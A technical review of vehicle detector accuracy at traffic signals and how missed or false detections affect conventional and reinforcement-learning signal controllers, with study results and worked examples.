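Indiana stopped installing cameras at its signals after a 2001 evaluation found that they missed calls at night and that headlights effectively lengthened their detection zones. Manufacturers blamed the camera positions, so the state built a test site in Noblesville to their preferences, with cameras 40 feet up. Rhodes and colleagues compared versions of the same three camera brands with loop detectors for 24 hours in May 2005 and again in September. They counted only errors longer than five seconds.

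| System | Missed calls, May | Missed calls, September |
|---|---|---|
| Autoscope | 14 | 23 |
| Peek | 46 | 147 |
| Iteris | 9 | 99 |

Each camera system made between 16 and 149 false calls per day. Across both tests, the loops missed one call and made one false call. Rhodes and colleagues advised the state not to use cameras for stop-line detection at signals. They also judged that the systems needed recalibrating just four months after the manufacturers set them up.

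The evidence for a decline is weaker than it looks from the totals, because two days can differ for many reasons and Peek had added an infrared unit just before the second test. Many of the missed calls were fairly harmless, since they involved right-turning drivers who had pulled past the stop line and could go on red when they found a gap. Such drivers accounted for 31 of Peek's 147 missed calls in September, but 82 others were through or right-turning vehicles that the software never registered, and the researchers could see no reason for this on the video.

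### Radar, thermal and combined sensors

Darkness and glare don't affect radar. Thermal cameras record heat instead of light, and their software looks for vehicles in the heat image much as it would in an ordinary one. Combined sensors merge camera images with radar data. The camera is better at measuring direction, which helps tell lanes apart, and radar is better at measuring distance.

In *Evaluation of Vehicle Detection Systems for Traffic Signal Operations*, Zender, Chang and Abdel-Rahim (2016) tested nine products at one junction in Moscow, Idaho, between February 2015 and January 2016. Every product covered the same two stop-line zones, one for the through lanes and one for the left-turn lane, with loops for comparison. The table shows false calls as a percentage of loop calls, with the through lanes in the first four columns of figures.

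| Sensor | Day | Night | Rain | Snow | Snow, left-turn lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video (4 products) | 2.0–5.4% | 9.6–13.7% | 6.1–9.9% | 8.0–23.9% | 20.5–36.2% |
| Radar (2) | 1.4–1.9% | 1.3–1.8% | 3.1–4.5% | 6.3–7.0% | 11.2–16.0% |
| Thermal (1) | 5.4% | 12.9% | 5.1% | 8.5% | 29.8% |
| Video with radar (2) | 4.7–4.8% | 1.0–11.3% | 4.6% | 5.3–14.0% | 19.6–23.3% |

The highest missed-call rate was 3.4%, from a radar unit at night. Many false calls in the left-turn lane came from cross-street drivers who cut the corner through the empty detection zone. Moving the stop line or reshaping the lane may reduce such errors more than buying a better sensor.

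Radar gave the fewest false calls in most conditions, but the result may not hold elsewhere. Zender and colleagues cite an earlier test of two radar units in which false calls reached 56% and missed calls 12% in snow. They also cite a test in which thermal cameras performed almost the same by day and night, whereas the Idaho unit's false calls in the through lanes more than doubled after dark. The two combined sensors differed about elevenfold at night, so a buyer can infer little about a sensor's accuracy from the label "hybrid".

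The snow figures come from only 19 hours and about 1,500 vehicles, and the report's markers of statistical significance are unreliable. The report marks a change from 4.5% to 4.6% as significant, although the samples are too small to show this, but does not mark a change from 9.6% to 26.9%. The large differences in the table are a safer guide than the markers.

### How far the errors have fallen

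The false-call percentages from Rantoul and Idaho can't be compared directly, because Rantoul's are shares of the camera's calls and Idaho's are shares of the loop's. Dividing Rantoul's false calls by its loop calls puts both on the same scale. The table shows false calls per 100 vehicles at the stop line and covers only video systems.

| Condition | Rantoul, mid-2000s | Idaho through lanes, 2015–16 | Idaho left-turn lane, 2015–16 |
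|---|---|---|---|
| Day (Rantoul: cloudy noon) | 3–7 | 2–5 | 5–11 |
| Night | 6–35 | 10–14 | 7–19 |
| Rain | 9–10 by day, 25–72 at night | 6–10 | 19–38 |
| Snow | 236–1,318 by day, 115–965 at night | 8–24 | 21–36 |

In ordinary daylight, the newer products were hardly better than the older ones. In snow, false calls fell from several per vehicle to well under one. Differences in weather and site may explain part of that drop, since the Rantoul cameras swung in the wind above tyre tracks. The Idaho rain and snow figures also combine day and night.

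These rates can't be carried over to neural-network detectors, which work and fail differently. The shape of the road and the height of the camera still limit them, so occlusion and blocked lenses remain problems. Grossman and colleagues write that evaluations of detectors have been "racing against obsolescence". Their own study of newer high-definition cameras measured failures rather than false and missed calls. At six junctions in the Twin Cities, they looked for periods when the camera's data departed from its usual pattern while an older detector's did not, then checked the weather and the video for a cause.

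The Iteris cameras had fewer failures overall than the Autoscope cameras, but a larger share of their failures came from weather and blocked lenses. The study had three weeks of signal data from four Autoscope sites and two Iteris sites, so it can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the site. An agency buying a neural-network detector should ask for its error rates in each weather and lighting condition, then measure them at its own junction.

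### Measuring a junction's own error rates

Testing a detector requires a more reliable reference. Working loops are the easiest choice, provided they have passed the checks in the previous section. Where there are none, someone has to watch recorded video, including periods when the detector placed no calls, to find vehicles it missed. The reference camera should be closer to the traffic or at a different angle, because fog or low sun that impairs the detector may also impair a camera beside it.

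Next, log every change in both detectors' states with the time, and let a program pick out disagreements. The two never switch at exactly the same moment, so the program needs some tolerance. At the Rantoul stop line, the rules for Autoscope and Iteris were as follows:

- A missed call: the camera placed no call from 2 seconds before a loop call began until 1 second after it ended.
- A false call: the loop registered nothing from 1 second before a camera call began until 2 seconds after it ended.
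- A dropped call: the camera's call ended more than 5 seconds before the loop's.
- A stuck-on call: the camera's call lasted more than 10 seconds after the loop's.

Peek's zones had a different shape, so its tolerances differed slightly. The researchers set the tolerances by comparing the program's results with errors people had found on video, then checked them on new recordings. A site with longer zones or slower traffic needs its own tolerances.

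A person then watches each disagreement, decides which detector was wrong, and notes the cause, because the remedy depends on it. Crews can clean a dirty lens or redraw a zone that a neighbour's headlights reach, but if a truck hides a lane, the camera has to be moved. This method misses errors that both detectors make at once, so it helps to watch a few random periods too.

The recordings should cover calm cloudy daylight as a baseline, then dawn, low sun, dusk, night, rain by day and by night, strong wind and, where they occur, fog and snow. Each condition needs several days of recording, because false-call rates can vary widely between days with similar conditions. At cloudy noon in Rantoul, Iteris's false-call rate in one lane was 2.5% on one day and 22.2% on another. In daytime rain, Autoscope's rate in the through lane was about 25% on two days and 4% on a third.

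Estimating the rate of rare errors takes many vehicles. If a detector misses none of n vehicles, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. On snowy nights in Rantoul, only 263 vehicles crossed the stop line, so a record of no missed calls is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.1%. Measuring a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 vehicles, and more if the errors come in bursts.

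The tester should report results separately for each lane and zone, because an average can hide one very bad lane. Besides percentages, the tester should record the number of false calls per hour and how long they lasted. For a learned policy that uses queue lengths, the tester also has to compare the detector's count with a person's count at regular intervals, which none of the tests above did. These records also show what kinds of fault a training simulator should imitate.

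Changing the settings usually reduces one kind of error but increases another. Raising a neural network's confidence threshold removes reflections but also some dimly lit cars. Vendors' adjustments in Rantoul had similar effects with older software. Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi (2008) found in *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems, Volume 1* that changes to Peek's zones reduced dropped calls at the stop line but increased false calls by day, and both false and missed calls at night. Autoscope's changes eliminated missed calls at the stop line at night but increased false calls.

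The tester should therefore repeat the whole measurement in all conditions after every change, and look for new kinds of error as well as the one the change was meant to fix. If the software accepts recorded video, the tester can run the same recordings at several settings and plot missed calls against false calls for each condition. The best setting may differ between lanes. At a quiet side street, where a missed driver may wait a long time, a few extra false calls are usually better than a missed call.

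## Tracing detector errors into the controller's decisions

A car missed by a detector can have no effect at one moment but leave the driver at a red light for minutes at another. The harm depends on how the controller uses its readings to choose a phase and whether later readings reveal the mistake.

### From the road to the green light

A detector produces raw calls, each with a start and an end. Software converts the calls into a number for each lane, usually a count or a queue estimate. It lists these numbers in a fixed order, often scaled to between 0 and 1, and adds the current phase. The policy takes this list, called a vector, and scores each phase. The controller turns the highest-scoring phase green, the queues change, and the detectors measure them again.

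No step in this chain checks the detector readings against the actual traffic. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for controllers trained in simulators, represents the observation as o = h(s), where h is everything the detectors do to the true state s. *MDRC* (2026) proposes a repair step between the detectors and the controller, because corrupted readings can otherwise pass directly between them.

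The table traces one detector error through the control loop. Each road has one lane, the controller gives the green to the road with the longer reported queue, and a camera misses five of the 12 cars waiting north–south. During the 12-second green, one car leaves every two seconds and two more cars arrive on each road. For simplicity, the example leaves out the yellow light.

| Step | North–south | East–west |
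|---|---|---|
| Cars waiting | 12 | 8 |
| Cars reported | 7 | 8 |
| Number in the vector (cars ÷ 20) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Next 12 seconds | Red | Green |
| Cars waiting afterwards | 14 | 4 |
| Cars reported, at the same miss rate | About 8 | 4 |

The controller gives north–south the green at the next decision, after its drivers have waited 12 seconds longer than they should have. The error wasted no green time, because both roads had enough cars to use all 12 seconds. Errors cause more delay when they give the green to a road with only one or two cars.

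### A simple model of the reported count

Suppose q vehicles are waiting, the detector misses each one with probability m, and it adds f false detections on average. The reported count then averages

(1 − m)q + f.

If the detector misses each car independently and makes no false detections, the count varies around this average with a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)q).

If the detectors miss 40% of the north–south cars in the same two queues and none of the east–west cars, the reported north–south queue averages 7.2 cars, with a standard deviation of 1.7. One camera system missed roughly that share of cars upstream in dense fog. About 56% of the time, the reported north–south queue is seven or fewer, and a rule that serves the longer reported queue wrongly chooses east–west. Another 21% of the time it is exactly eight, the same as the east–west queue, and the choice depends on how the rule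 breaks ties.

Averaging several readings removes the random error but leaves the bias, so the north–south figure settles near 7.2 and the wrong choice becomes almost certain. If the engineer knew that the camera missed 40% of cars, dividing each reading by 0.6 would correct the bias, and a single reading would then lead to the wrong choice only about 6% of the time.

The comparison is also usually right when both cameras are equally bad. With 40% of vehicles missed on each road, the average counts are 7.2 and 4.8, and the rule picks the shorter queue only about 9% of the time. For a controller that compares queues, a difference in miss rates between lanes can therefore do more harm than a high miss rate everywhere. A single accuracy figure for the whole junction does not show that difference.

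Actuated control, by contrast, needs only one detection, so missed detections affect it most when few cars are waiting. The chance of missing all 12 cars at once is 0.4 to the power of 12, or about one in 60,000. With one car waiting, it is 40%.

### Queue estimates that drift

Where detectors cover only part of a lane, software often computes the queue as arrivals minus departures:

new queue = old queue + cars counted at the advance zone − cars counted at the stop-bar zone.

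Each counting error stays in the total. If an advance detector counts 3% low on a road with 600 cars an hour, the estimate can be 18 cars short after an hour. Errors in both directions build up more slowly. If the detector misses 3% of cars and counts another 3% twice, the errors cancel on average, and the typical error after 600 cars is about six cars.

The direction of the drift depends on which detector miscounts. A low count at the stop line makes the estimate too high, because some departures go unrecorded. This can happen at the peak, when long stop-line loops count closely spaced cars as one. If both detectors miss the same share of cars, the estimate is too low by that share but doesn't drift.

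A low queue estimate is especially harmful if the controller ends the green when the estimate reaches zero. Suppose 20 cars arrive in each two-minute cycle and the advance detector counts 3% low. On average, 0.6 of a car is left behind each cycle, so after 30 cycles about 18 cars are waiting at the junction while the estimated queue is zero.

The software has to reset the estimate from time to time using other evidence. Amini, Pedarsani and colleagues developed an algorithm to learn the detectors' bias from noisy advance and stop-bar counts. They proved that it does so, and tested it in simulation and on data from a junction in Beaufort, North Carolina. Their key assumption, that the controller knows whether the queue is empty, could be false if the stop-bar detector is faulty.

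### SURTRAC's queue corrections

SURTRAC, an adaptive system from Carnegie Mellon University, began running nine signals in Pittsburgh in June 2012. It uses scheduling instead of reinforcement learning. As often as once a second, it groups approaching cars into clusters and finds the order of serving them that minimizes total delay. It needs good queue estimates, as learned policies usually do.

*SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes camera zones at the stop line, upstream, and on the roads leading out of each junction. The exit zones of one junction also serve as the upstream zones of the next, so a faulty exit zone corrupts the queue estimate at the neighbouring junction.

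After watching the system for a year, Xie, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control*, added several corrections:

- The estimate can't fall below zero or rise above the number of cars the road can hold.
- If a road has green and its stop-line zones stay empty for about four seconds, the software sets the queue to zero.
- If a road has red and cars stand on both the advance and stop-line zones for about six seconds, the software sets the queue to the road's full capacity. This matters most for cameras in heavy traffic, which have difficulty finding the gaps between cars.
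- Every five minutes, the software divides the arrival rate by the departure rate. If the ratio is below 1, it assumes that the advance detectors are missing cars and divides their counts by the ratio.

If an advance detector counts 582 of 600 cars, the ratio is 0.97, and dividing 582 by 0.97 gives 600. Xie and colleagues tested this correction in a SUMO model of the Pittsburgh network with morning rush-hour traffic, averaging 100 runs for each setting. As the advance detectors missed more cars, up to half of them, average speed fell markedly without the correction but stayed near its best level with it.

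The correction assumes the stop-line count is accurate, so if the stop-line zones miss 10% of cars and the advance zones miss 13%, the corrected count is still only 90% of the traffic. It can also fail while a queue is growing. If 600 cars arrive, 560 leave, and the advance detector misses 5% of the arrivals, the ratio of advance count to stop-line count is 570/560. Because this is above 1, the software makes no correction, although 30 cars are missing.

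On the street, the ratio varied greatly through the day at the network's central junction, partly because of detector errors and partly because cars parked along the road or used side streets between the zones. The same division also corrects for cars that join the road after the advance zone, so it can improve the estimate even when every detector works.

### Lanes stuck at zero and lanes stuck on

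A rule that serves the longest reported queue may never give green to a left-turn lane that has its own phase and a detector stuck at zero. Max-pressure control neglects the lane too, because its pressure, the reported queue minus the downstream queue, can't be more than zero. If the lane shares a phase with a working lane, it still gets green, though less often than it should. If the stuck-at-zero detector is downstream, max-pressure control treats the road ahead as clear and sends cars into it even when it is full.

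Limiting how long any phase may stay red guarantees each phase some green time. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) builds such a limit into a controller that combines max-pressure rules with learned weights. The limit alone doesn't give a busy lane enough green. If a lane gets a 12-second green after every 120 seconds of red, and each green clears six cars, it can serve about 160 cars an hour. If more cars than that arrive, the queue keeps growing.

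SURTRAC can detect some kinds of missing data. When a junction loses its connection to a neighbour for more than about 20 seconds, the road between them may get far too little green time, because no new cars appear in the estimate. The detectors normally send data every second, so the software soon detects when data stop arriving and uses the recent flow at the stop line instead. A detector stuck at zero keeps sending data, so this check doesn't catch it.

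A lane whose detector is stuck on takes green time from the others. Suppose a camera keeps reporting nine cars in an empty lane. Under the longest-queue rule, that lane keeps its green until another lane reports ten. On a side street where one car arrives each minute, the first driver would wait about ten minutes. Actuated control limits this with a maximum green, but a constant call can use up that maximum in every cycle.

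### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

A growing queue partly makes up for a steady miss rate. If a detector misses 40% of a lane's cars, the lane's queue has to be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as long as an accurately counted one to get the same priority. Its drivers wait longer, but the queue eventually grows long enough to get a green light.

Zhu and Tan simulated 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China, where a max-pressure controller used queue counts from detectors that missed cars on 30% of lanes. When the detectors missed 10% of cars on those lanes, average delay was about 193.5 seconds, compared with 193.0 seconds with accurate counts. When they missed 50%, delay rose to 220.5 seconds, about 14% more than with accurate counts. With the miss rate held at 30%, increasing the share of affected lanes from 10% to 50% raised delay only slightly.

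Other errors get worse as the queue grows. A detection zone 50 metres long holds about seven cars, so the reading stays at seven whether seven or 30 cars are waiting. If a longer zone on another road gives a reading of eight, the controller will rank that road as busier, even when 30 cars are waiting on the first. In *Sim2Signal*, short detection zones typically did more harm than noise or dead lanes.

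Computed queue lengths have a similar limit. Once the queue reaches the advance zone, a car stands on the detector, which can't count the cars behind it. The estimate therefore stops rising when the queue is longest. The road gets too little green time, and the queue may spread back until it blocks the junction upstream. SURTRAC partly avoids this because each junction sends its neighbours a forecast of how many cars will leave towards them.

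### Different traffic, same reading

State aliasing, introduced earlier with an undetected motorcycle, also affects busy lanes. Suppose the north–south camera counts seven cars and the east–west camera eight. In clear weather, the true queues are seven and eight, and east–west should get green. In dense fog, if the north–south camera misses 40% of its cars, the true queues may be 12 and eight, and north–south should get green.

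Suppose there is dense fog 5% of the time, and queues of seven and 12 are equally common. A queue of seven always reads seven in clear weather, while a queue of 12 reads seven in fog about 23% of the time. Of the readings of seven that come from these two cases, about 1% come from fog. A policy trained on this mixture will learn to serve east–west, which is right for about 99% of these readings but wrong whenever the queue is actually 12. An additional input, such as a visibility sensor reading, could separate the two cases.

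Bad weather also causes errors on many lanes at once. A nick in one loop's wire affects one lane, and the controller still has good readings from the others. Rain wets every approach, so headlight reflections can cause false calls on all the cameras at the junction and at neighbouring junctions.

Errors that are the same in every lane don't always cancel. Suppose rain adds three false cars to each lane. A phase with two lanes and five real cars is counted as 11, while a phase with one lane and seven real cars is counted as 10, so a controller that picks the highest count gives the green to the smaller queue. Drivers also slow down in the rain, which changes the effect of each green. *Sim2Signal* simulates faulty detectors and wet-weather driving separately, but on a wet evening they occur together.

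### Readings outside the training range

An error in a reported queue affects max-pressure control predictably, because a higher reported queue always raises the pressure. A neural network has no such rule unless its designers build one in. Training improves the network's scores for the input vectors that occur in the simulator, but does little to constrain its scores for other vectors.

Suppose the queues in training rarely exceeded 20 cars. Many networks are built from units whose output is a straight line with a bend, so outside the training range a score tends to keep the slope it had at the edge. If that slope is slightly downward, a snow-covered camera that reports 60 cars could lower the lane's priority. The policy may also fail when each number is normal but the combination isn't. For example, a lane might still report nine cars after a minute of green, when in the simulator the queue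 would have shrunk.

van der Vleuten (2021), in *Using Deep Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning to Improve Traffic Flow*, a bachelor's thesis, tested the learned controller CoLight with some junctions unobserved. With no information from those junctions, average travel time was 1,146 seconds. A combination of max-pressure and fixed-time control took 402 seconds. Missing information alone therefore doesn't explain the poor result, since a simpler method did far better. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from unfamiliar inputs, because the two methods also choose phases differently.

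### Rewards computed from the same bad readings

For a controller that keeps learning on the street, one detector fault can corrupt both the observation and the reward.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting north–south and one is waiting east–west, but the north–south detector is stuck at zero. The reward is minus the number of waiting cars, each green clears up to six cars, and no more cars arrive.

| Green goes to | Cars left waiting | True reward | Reward from the detectors |
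|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | 7 | −7 | −1 |
| East–west | 12 | −12 | 0 |

The true reward is five higher for north–south, but the reported reward is one higher for east–west. Continued learning will strengthen the wrong preference. The controller will also serve north–south less often, so it will have less experience of that choice to learn from.

When the detector misses 40% of cars, each car that leaves the lane improves the reward by only 0.6 on average, so the controller undervalues that road. A stuck-on detector reads nine both before and after the green, so serving the lane never improves the reward. A fixed longest-queue rule gives such a lane too much green, while a controller that keeps learning from the faulty reward would tend to give it too little.

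Choosing a different reward doesn't remove the problem. In the survey that Chen and colleagues cite, 9% of studies used waiting times as the reward and 4% used the number of vehicles served, but on the street, detectors supply these measurements too. If the count of vehicles served comes from a failed stop-line detector, the controller earns no reward for giving that lane a green light.

### Are underestimates worse than overestimates?

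Xie and colleagues argue that a signal should normally avoid underestimating queues. If SURTRAC overestimates a queue, the green continues for about four seconds after the last car leaves, then SURTRAC resets the estimate to zero. The extra time can also act as a buffer for unexpected cars. If SURTRAC underestimates the queue, some cars remain after the green, and its estimates in later cycles omit them. The delay gets much worse if the remaining queue reaches the upstream junction.

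*On the performance of adaptive traffic signal control* (2009) estimated queues from a single loop detector, checked the estimates against separate observations, and found that moderate overestimation may significantly improve control. It cited this as a reason to include arriving traffic in the controller's state. An inflated queue can stand in for cars that are about to arrive, so a controller that already counts those cars should gain less from overestimation.

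This evidence comes from adaptive controllers that calculate their timings, and it doesn't establish a general rule for learned policies. Zhu and Tan measured the harm from missed cars but didn't test false detections for comparison.

For a controller that compares queues, overestimating the queue on one road has the same effect as underestimating it on another. If 12 cars wait north–south and eight wait east–west, either five false cars on the east–west road or five missed cars on the north–south road would change the controller's choice. In max-pressure control, false cars on a downstream road lower the priority of the road that feeds it, which can leave drivers waiting upstream.

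The advantage of overestimating also depends on the controller finding the mistake quickly. SURTRAC can reset its estimate of a queue when the stop-line zones are empty, but the reset never happens if a reflection or a stuck-on call keeps a zone occupied. A policy without such a check may waste green time on the same nonexistent cars every cycle.

Traffic volume matters as well. Suppose a false call on an empty side street stops a two-lane main road for R = 20 seconds, including the changes of phase. If cars arrive steadily at λ per second and leave at up to s per second once the light is green, the total delay is

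λR² / (2(1 − λ/s)).

The table gives the delay from one false call when s = 1, meaning that each lane releases a car every two seconds. For comparison, a missed call that leaves one side-street driver waiting two extra minutes adds 120 vehicle-seconds of delay.

| Main-road traffic | Delay from one false call |
|---|---|
| 720 cars an hour | 50 vehicle-seconds |
| 1,800 cars an hour | 200 vehicle-seconds |
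| 3,240 cars an hour | 1,800 vehicle-seconds |

The missed call causes more total delay on the quiet road, and the false call causes more on the two busier ones. Total delay is the same whether 20 drivers each lose six seconds or one driver loses two minutes. An agency that wants to avoid very long waits may still prefer false calls to missed ones on a busy road, and a policy trained only to reduce total delay won't learn that preference.

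## Training a controller to cope with bad readings

A policy trained on exact data doesn't learn to recognize wrong readings. The obvious remedy is to add errors to the simulator during training. The reward usually still comes from the true queues, so over many simulated hours the policy can learn to use other inputs when a detector fails. Researchers have also changed the neural network's structure, its inputs and the quantity it learns to predict.

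### Simulated failures and dropout

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated one four-way junction in AIMSUN, a commercial traffic simulator, using morning traffic from a real junction. Each approach had four lanes, and the policy chose one of four phases every ten seconds. At every step, a working detector had a 1% chance of failing, and a failed one, which read zero, had a 5% chance of recovering. Detectors were therefore out of order about 17% of the time (1/(1 + 5)), and each failure lasted 20 steps on average. A second scenario divided both chances by ten, so detectors were out of order for the same share of the time but each failure lasted ten times as long. In a third, one reading stayed at zero for two hours of a four-hour run.

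The policy received one number per phase, the longest queue among that phase's lanes. A failed detector changes this number only if it covers the lane with the longest queue. The policy also received the time since each phase was last green, which doesn't depend on any detector. A later comparison, *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), describes the method as also using historical patterns, but the closest thing to that in the 2019 paper is these elapsed times.

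The last component was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. Because any unit may be missing, the network can't rely on a single one and has to learn several ways to reach a decision. The table gives average travel time in seconds for failures of single lane detectors and for failures that zero the whole reading for a phase.

| Failure | Lane, no dropout | Lane, dropout | Phase, no dropout | Phase, dropout |
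|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bursts | 314.5 | 222.3 | 355.0 | 286.3 |
| Bursts ten times longer | 258.6 | 233.4 | 436.8 | 280.8 |
| One reading at zero for two hours | 222.9 | 214.6 | 241.0 | 234.3 |

With perfect data, the learned controller took 202.0 seconds, actuated control 300.4 and fixed-time control 341.1. When trained with dropout, the learned controller always did better with broken detectors than actuated control did with working ones. Without dropout, it did worse than fixed-time control in two of the six cases. A policy trained without detector failures became erratic when they occurred.

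The margin over actuated control is probably too large, because the actuated controller ran on AIMSUN's default settings. Rodrigues and Azevedo also tested each policy on the same kind of failure it had trained with. Using the longest queue to represent a phase protects only against readings that are too low. If a stuck-on detector reports nine cars in an empty lane, the controller takes nine as the phase's queue length whenever the real queues are shorter.

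### Random noise on queue counts

A working detector can also miscount. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Tan, Sharma and Sarkar (2020) added a random whole number, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, to every queue reading. At noise level 5 the error rarely exceeds five cars either way, and a reading can't fall below zero. They simulated one junction in SUMO, with about five times as much traffic north–south as east–west, and trained one set of policies on exact queue readings and another on readings with level 5 noise. They tested both sets at noise levels from 0 to 10, averaging 25 runs for each result.

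The table shows the average reward, which is minus the number of queuing cars, with an extra penalty for overfull lanes. Values nearer zero are better.

| Inputs besides the phase | Trained clean: noise 0 | 5 | 10 | Trained with noise: noise 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queues | −2.40 | −8.29 | −9.22 | −6.86 | −3.71 | −3.47 |
| Pressures | −2.60 | −6.60 | −7.25 | −5.52 | −3.30 | −3.24 |
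| Queues, loop counts | −3.11 | −4.29 | −5.65 | −5.00 | −2.71 | −2.76 |
| Queues, loop speeds | −3.95 | −5.14 | −6.26 | −6.13 | −2.78 | −2.80 |
| Queues, loop counts and speeds | −4.28 | −12.55 | −13.43 | −3.63 | −3.12 | −3.13 |

Training with noise helped a great deal when the noise was there. On clean data, four of the five noise-trained policies did worse than their clean-trained counterparts, and the queue-only policy's penalty nearly tripled. A junction whose detectors mostly work would pay that price most of the time. If noise of level 5 is present for a fraction x of the time, the two queue-only policies break even when

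2.40(1 − x) + 8.29x = 6.86(1 − x) + 3.71x,

which gives x ≈ 0.49. Noise would have to be present about half the time before this kind of training paid off.

Part of the loss in performance probably comes from the size of the noise. An average reward of −2.40 means an average of at most about 2.4 cars queuing at the whole junction, so errors of up to five cars in each reading were large compared with the true counts. The noise also biases readings upward near zero, because an empty lane's reading can go up but not down. A policy trained on such readings may learn to discount a reading of one or two cars, even when the data are clean and the cars are really there.

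Tan and colleagues also tested errors caused by trucks. Each truck approaching in the through lane of the quieter east–west road could make a camera undercount that lane or a loop overcount it. When trucks made up 20% of traffic, the clean-trained policy averaged −25.9 with undercounts and −85.3 with overcounts, while the noise-trained policy averaged −20.2 and −18.3. Overcounts hurt the clean-trained policy much more than undercounts in this test, most likely because false cars on a quiet road take green time from the busy one. The clean-trained policy used the inputs in the last row of the table and may not have finished learning, so the gap between the two policies is probably exaggerated.

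### Randomizing the whole simulator

Domain randomization varies many features of the simulator at once. Each training run draws a setting μ, such as a particular miss rate, driving style and traffic volume, from a range M. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest total reward averaged over that range:

π* = argmax E[ total reward of π in setting μ ], with μ drawn from M.

The real junction, it is hoped, will resemble one of the settings.

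In *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, Müller and Sabatelli (2023) trained policies on a SUMO model of a junction in Lemgo, Germany, then tested them on a model of the same junction in VISSIM, a commercial simulator whose cars drive differently. For each simulated hour, the program drew new probabilities of missing a vehicle (0–6%), counting a moving vehicle as queuing (0–6%) and subtracting 2, 6 or 10 seconds from a recorded waiting time (0–10%). It also varied driver behaviour, vehicle size and traffic volume.

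They compared this with a meta-learning method called MAML, which looks for starting weights θ that a few updates can adapt to a new setting. For each simulated setting i with loss Lᵢ, the method takes a trial step

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where α is the step size, and then adjusts θ to reduce the sum of Lᵢ(θᵢ′) over all the settings. In the test, the fine-tuned version had five extra simulated hours in VISSIM to adapt. The table averages three detector-noise settings that the policies had not trained on.

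| Training | Queue (m) | Vehicle wait (s) | Pedestrian wait (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 13.7 | 206.2 | 3.5 |
| Domain randomization | 10.0 | 136.6 | 3.4 |
| Meta-learning | 9.4 | 98.3 | 4.9 |
| Meta-learning, fine-tuned | 9.5 | 101.0 | 4.7 |

Meta-learning shortened vehicle waits partly by making pedestrians wait longer, and the controller did not learn at all until the researchers halved the length of the training runs. Fine-tuning improved the total reward in two noise settings and lowered it in the third. Müller and Sabatelli suspect the cause is the reward, which during fine-tuning comes from the same noisy detectors as the observation.

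The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from training with detector noise, because the driving and traffic varied too. The noise was also mild, with a limit of 6%, whereas the Rantoul cameras missed 14–40% of vehicles upstream in dense fog. No detector in the Lemgo model failed outright. There was no fixed-time or actuated controller for comparison, so it is unclear whether the randomized policies beat an ordinary signal.

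*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses a strong baseline, an optimized actuated controller. A policy trained on several demand patterns consistently beat it, even when demand was very unlike anything in training. The study leaves imperfect data and detector failures to future work.

### Learning the spread of outcomes

An ordinary Q-value is an average. If choosing a phase usually leads to a total reward of −10 but one time in ten to −100, its Q-value is −19, a result that never occurs. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the network to predict the whole distribution of total rewards. For any τ between 0 and 1, it estimates Z_τ(s, a), the level below which the total reward falls with probability τ. The average of Z_τ over all τ is the Q-value, and the policy still picks the phase with the highest average, so the method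 doesn't make the controller more cautious about rare disasters. Any benefit has to come from steadier training, for instance because single extreme results change the estimates less.

Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, trained an ordinary network and a distributional one separately and blended their scores for each phase, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Both networks can run on any road layout. They were trained on complete data from small artificial networks, then controlled simulations of Manhattan (75 signals) and Luxembourg (22 signals) without further training. To simulate missing data, the researchers set the speed and position readings of 20%, 40% or 60% of vehicles to zero. The table gives travel time relative to fixed-time control.

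| Network and controller | 20% missing | 40% missing | 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, blended | −49% | −45% | −42% |
| Manhattan, ordinary network alone | −48% | −38% | −33% |
| Luxembourg, blended | −25% | −14% | −8% |
| Luxembourg, ordinary network alone | −15% | −5% | +10% |

The blend lost less as data went missing, even though neither network had trained with gaps. But Shi and colleagues didn't report the distributional network on its own in this test, and averaging two separately trained networks often helps regardless of what they predict. The fault is also milder than a missed call, which removes the vehicle altogether, because the controller always knew which lane each vehicle was in.

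### Memory and elapsed time

Other controllers train on traffic they only partly detect. Shi and colleagues cite a 2020 result in which learned signal controllers at one to five junctions still improved traffic when they detected only a small share of vehicles.

The time since a lane last had a green light is easy to measure and can help a policy cope with bad readings, but how much it helps depends on how busy the lane is. Suppose cars arrive at random, one every 20 seconds on average. After 100 seconds of red, five cars should be waiting, and the chance that none has arrived is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A policy can therefore learn to serve that lane even if its detector reads zero. If a car arrives only every five minutes on average, the chance of an empty lane after the same red is 72%, so the elapsed time is little help in judging whether a car is waiting.

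A network with memory can in principle infer more, because it carries a running summary from step to step and so approximates the belief b described earlier. For example, a lane that still reads zero after several long reds probably has a dead detector. In *HALight*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined memory with messages between neighbouring junctions, which can warn of approaching cars. They simulated two road networks in Hangzhou, with nine and 16 junctions. At the start of each simulated hour, each incoming lane had a fixed chance of reading zero for the whole hour, and the policy received no label identifying the failed lanes. The table gives average travel time in seconds.

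| Network and traffic | Fixed-time | No lanes missing | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junctions, moderate | 196.7 | 183.0 | 189.9 | 189.9 | 190.7 | 192.0 |
| 9 junctions, heavy | 212.3 | 189.4 | 199.7 | 199.3 | 208.0 | 208.0 |
| 16 junctions, moderate | 308.2 | 295.2 | 299.9 | 301.8 | 302.9 | 304.6 |
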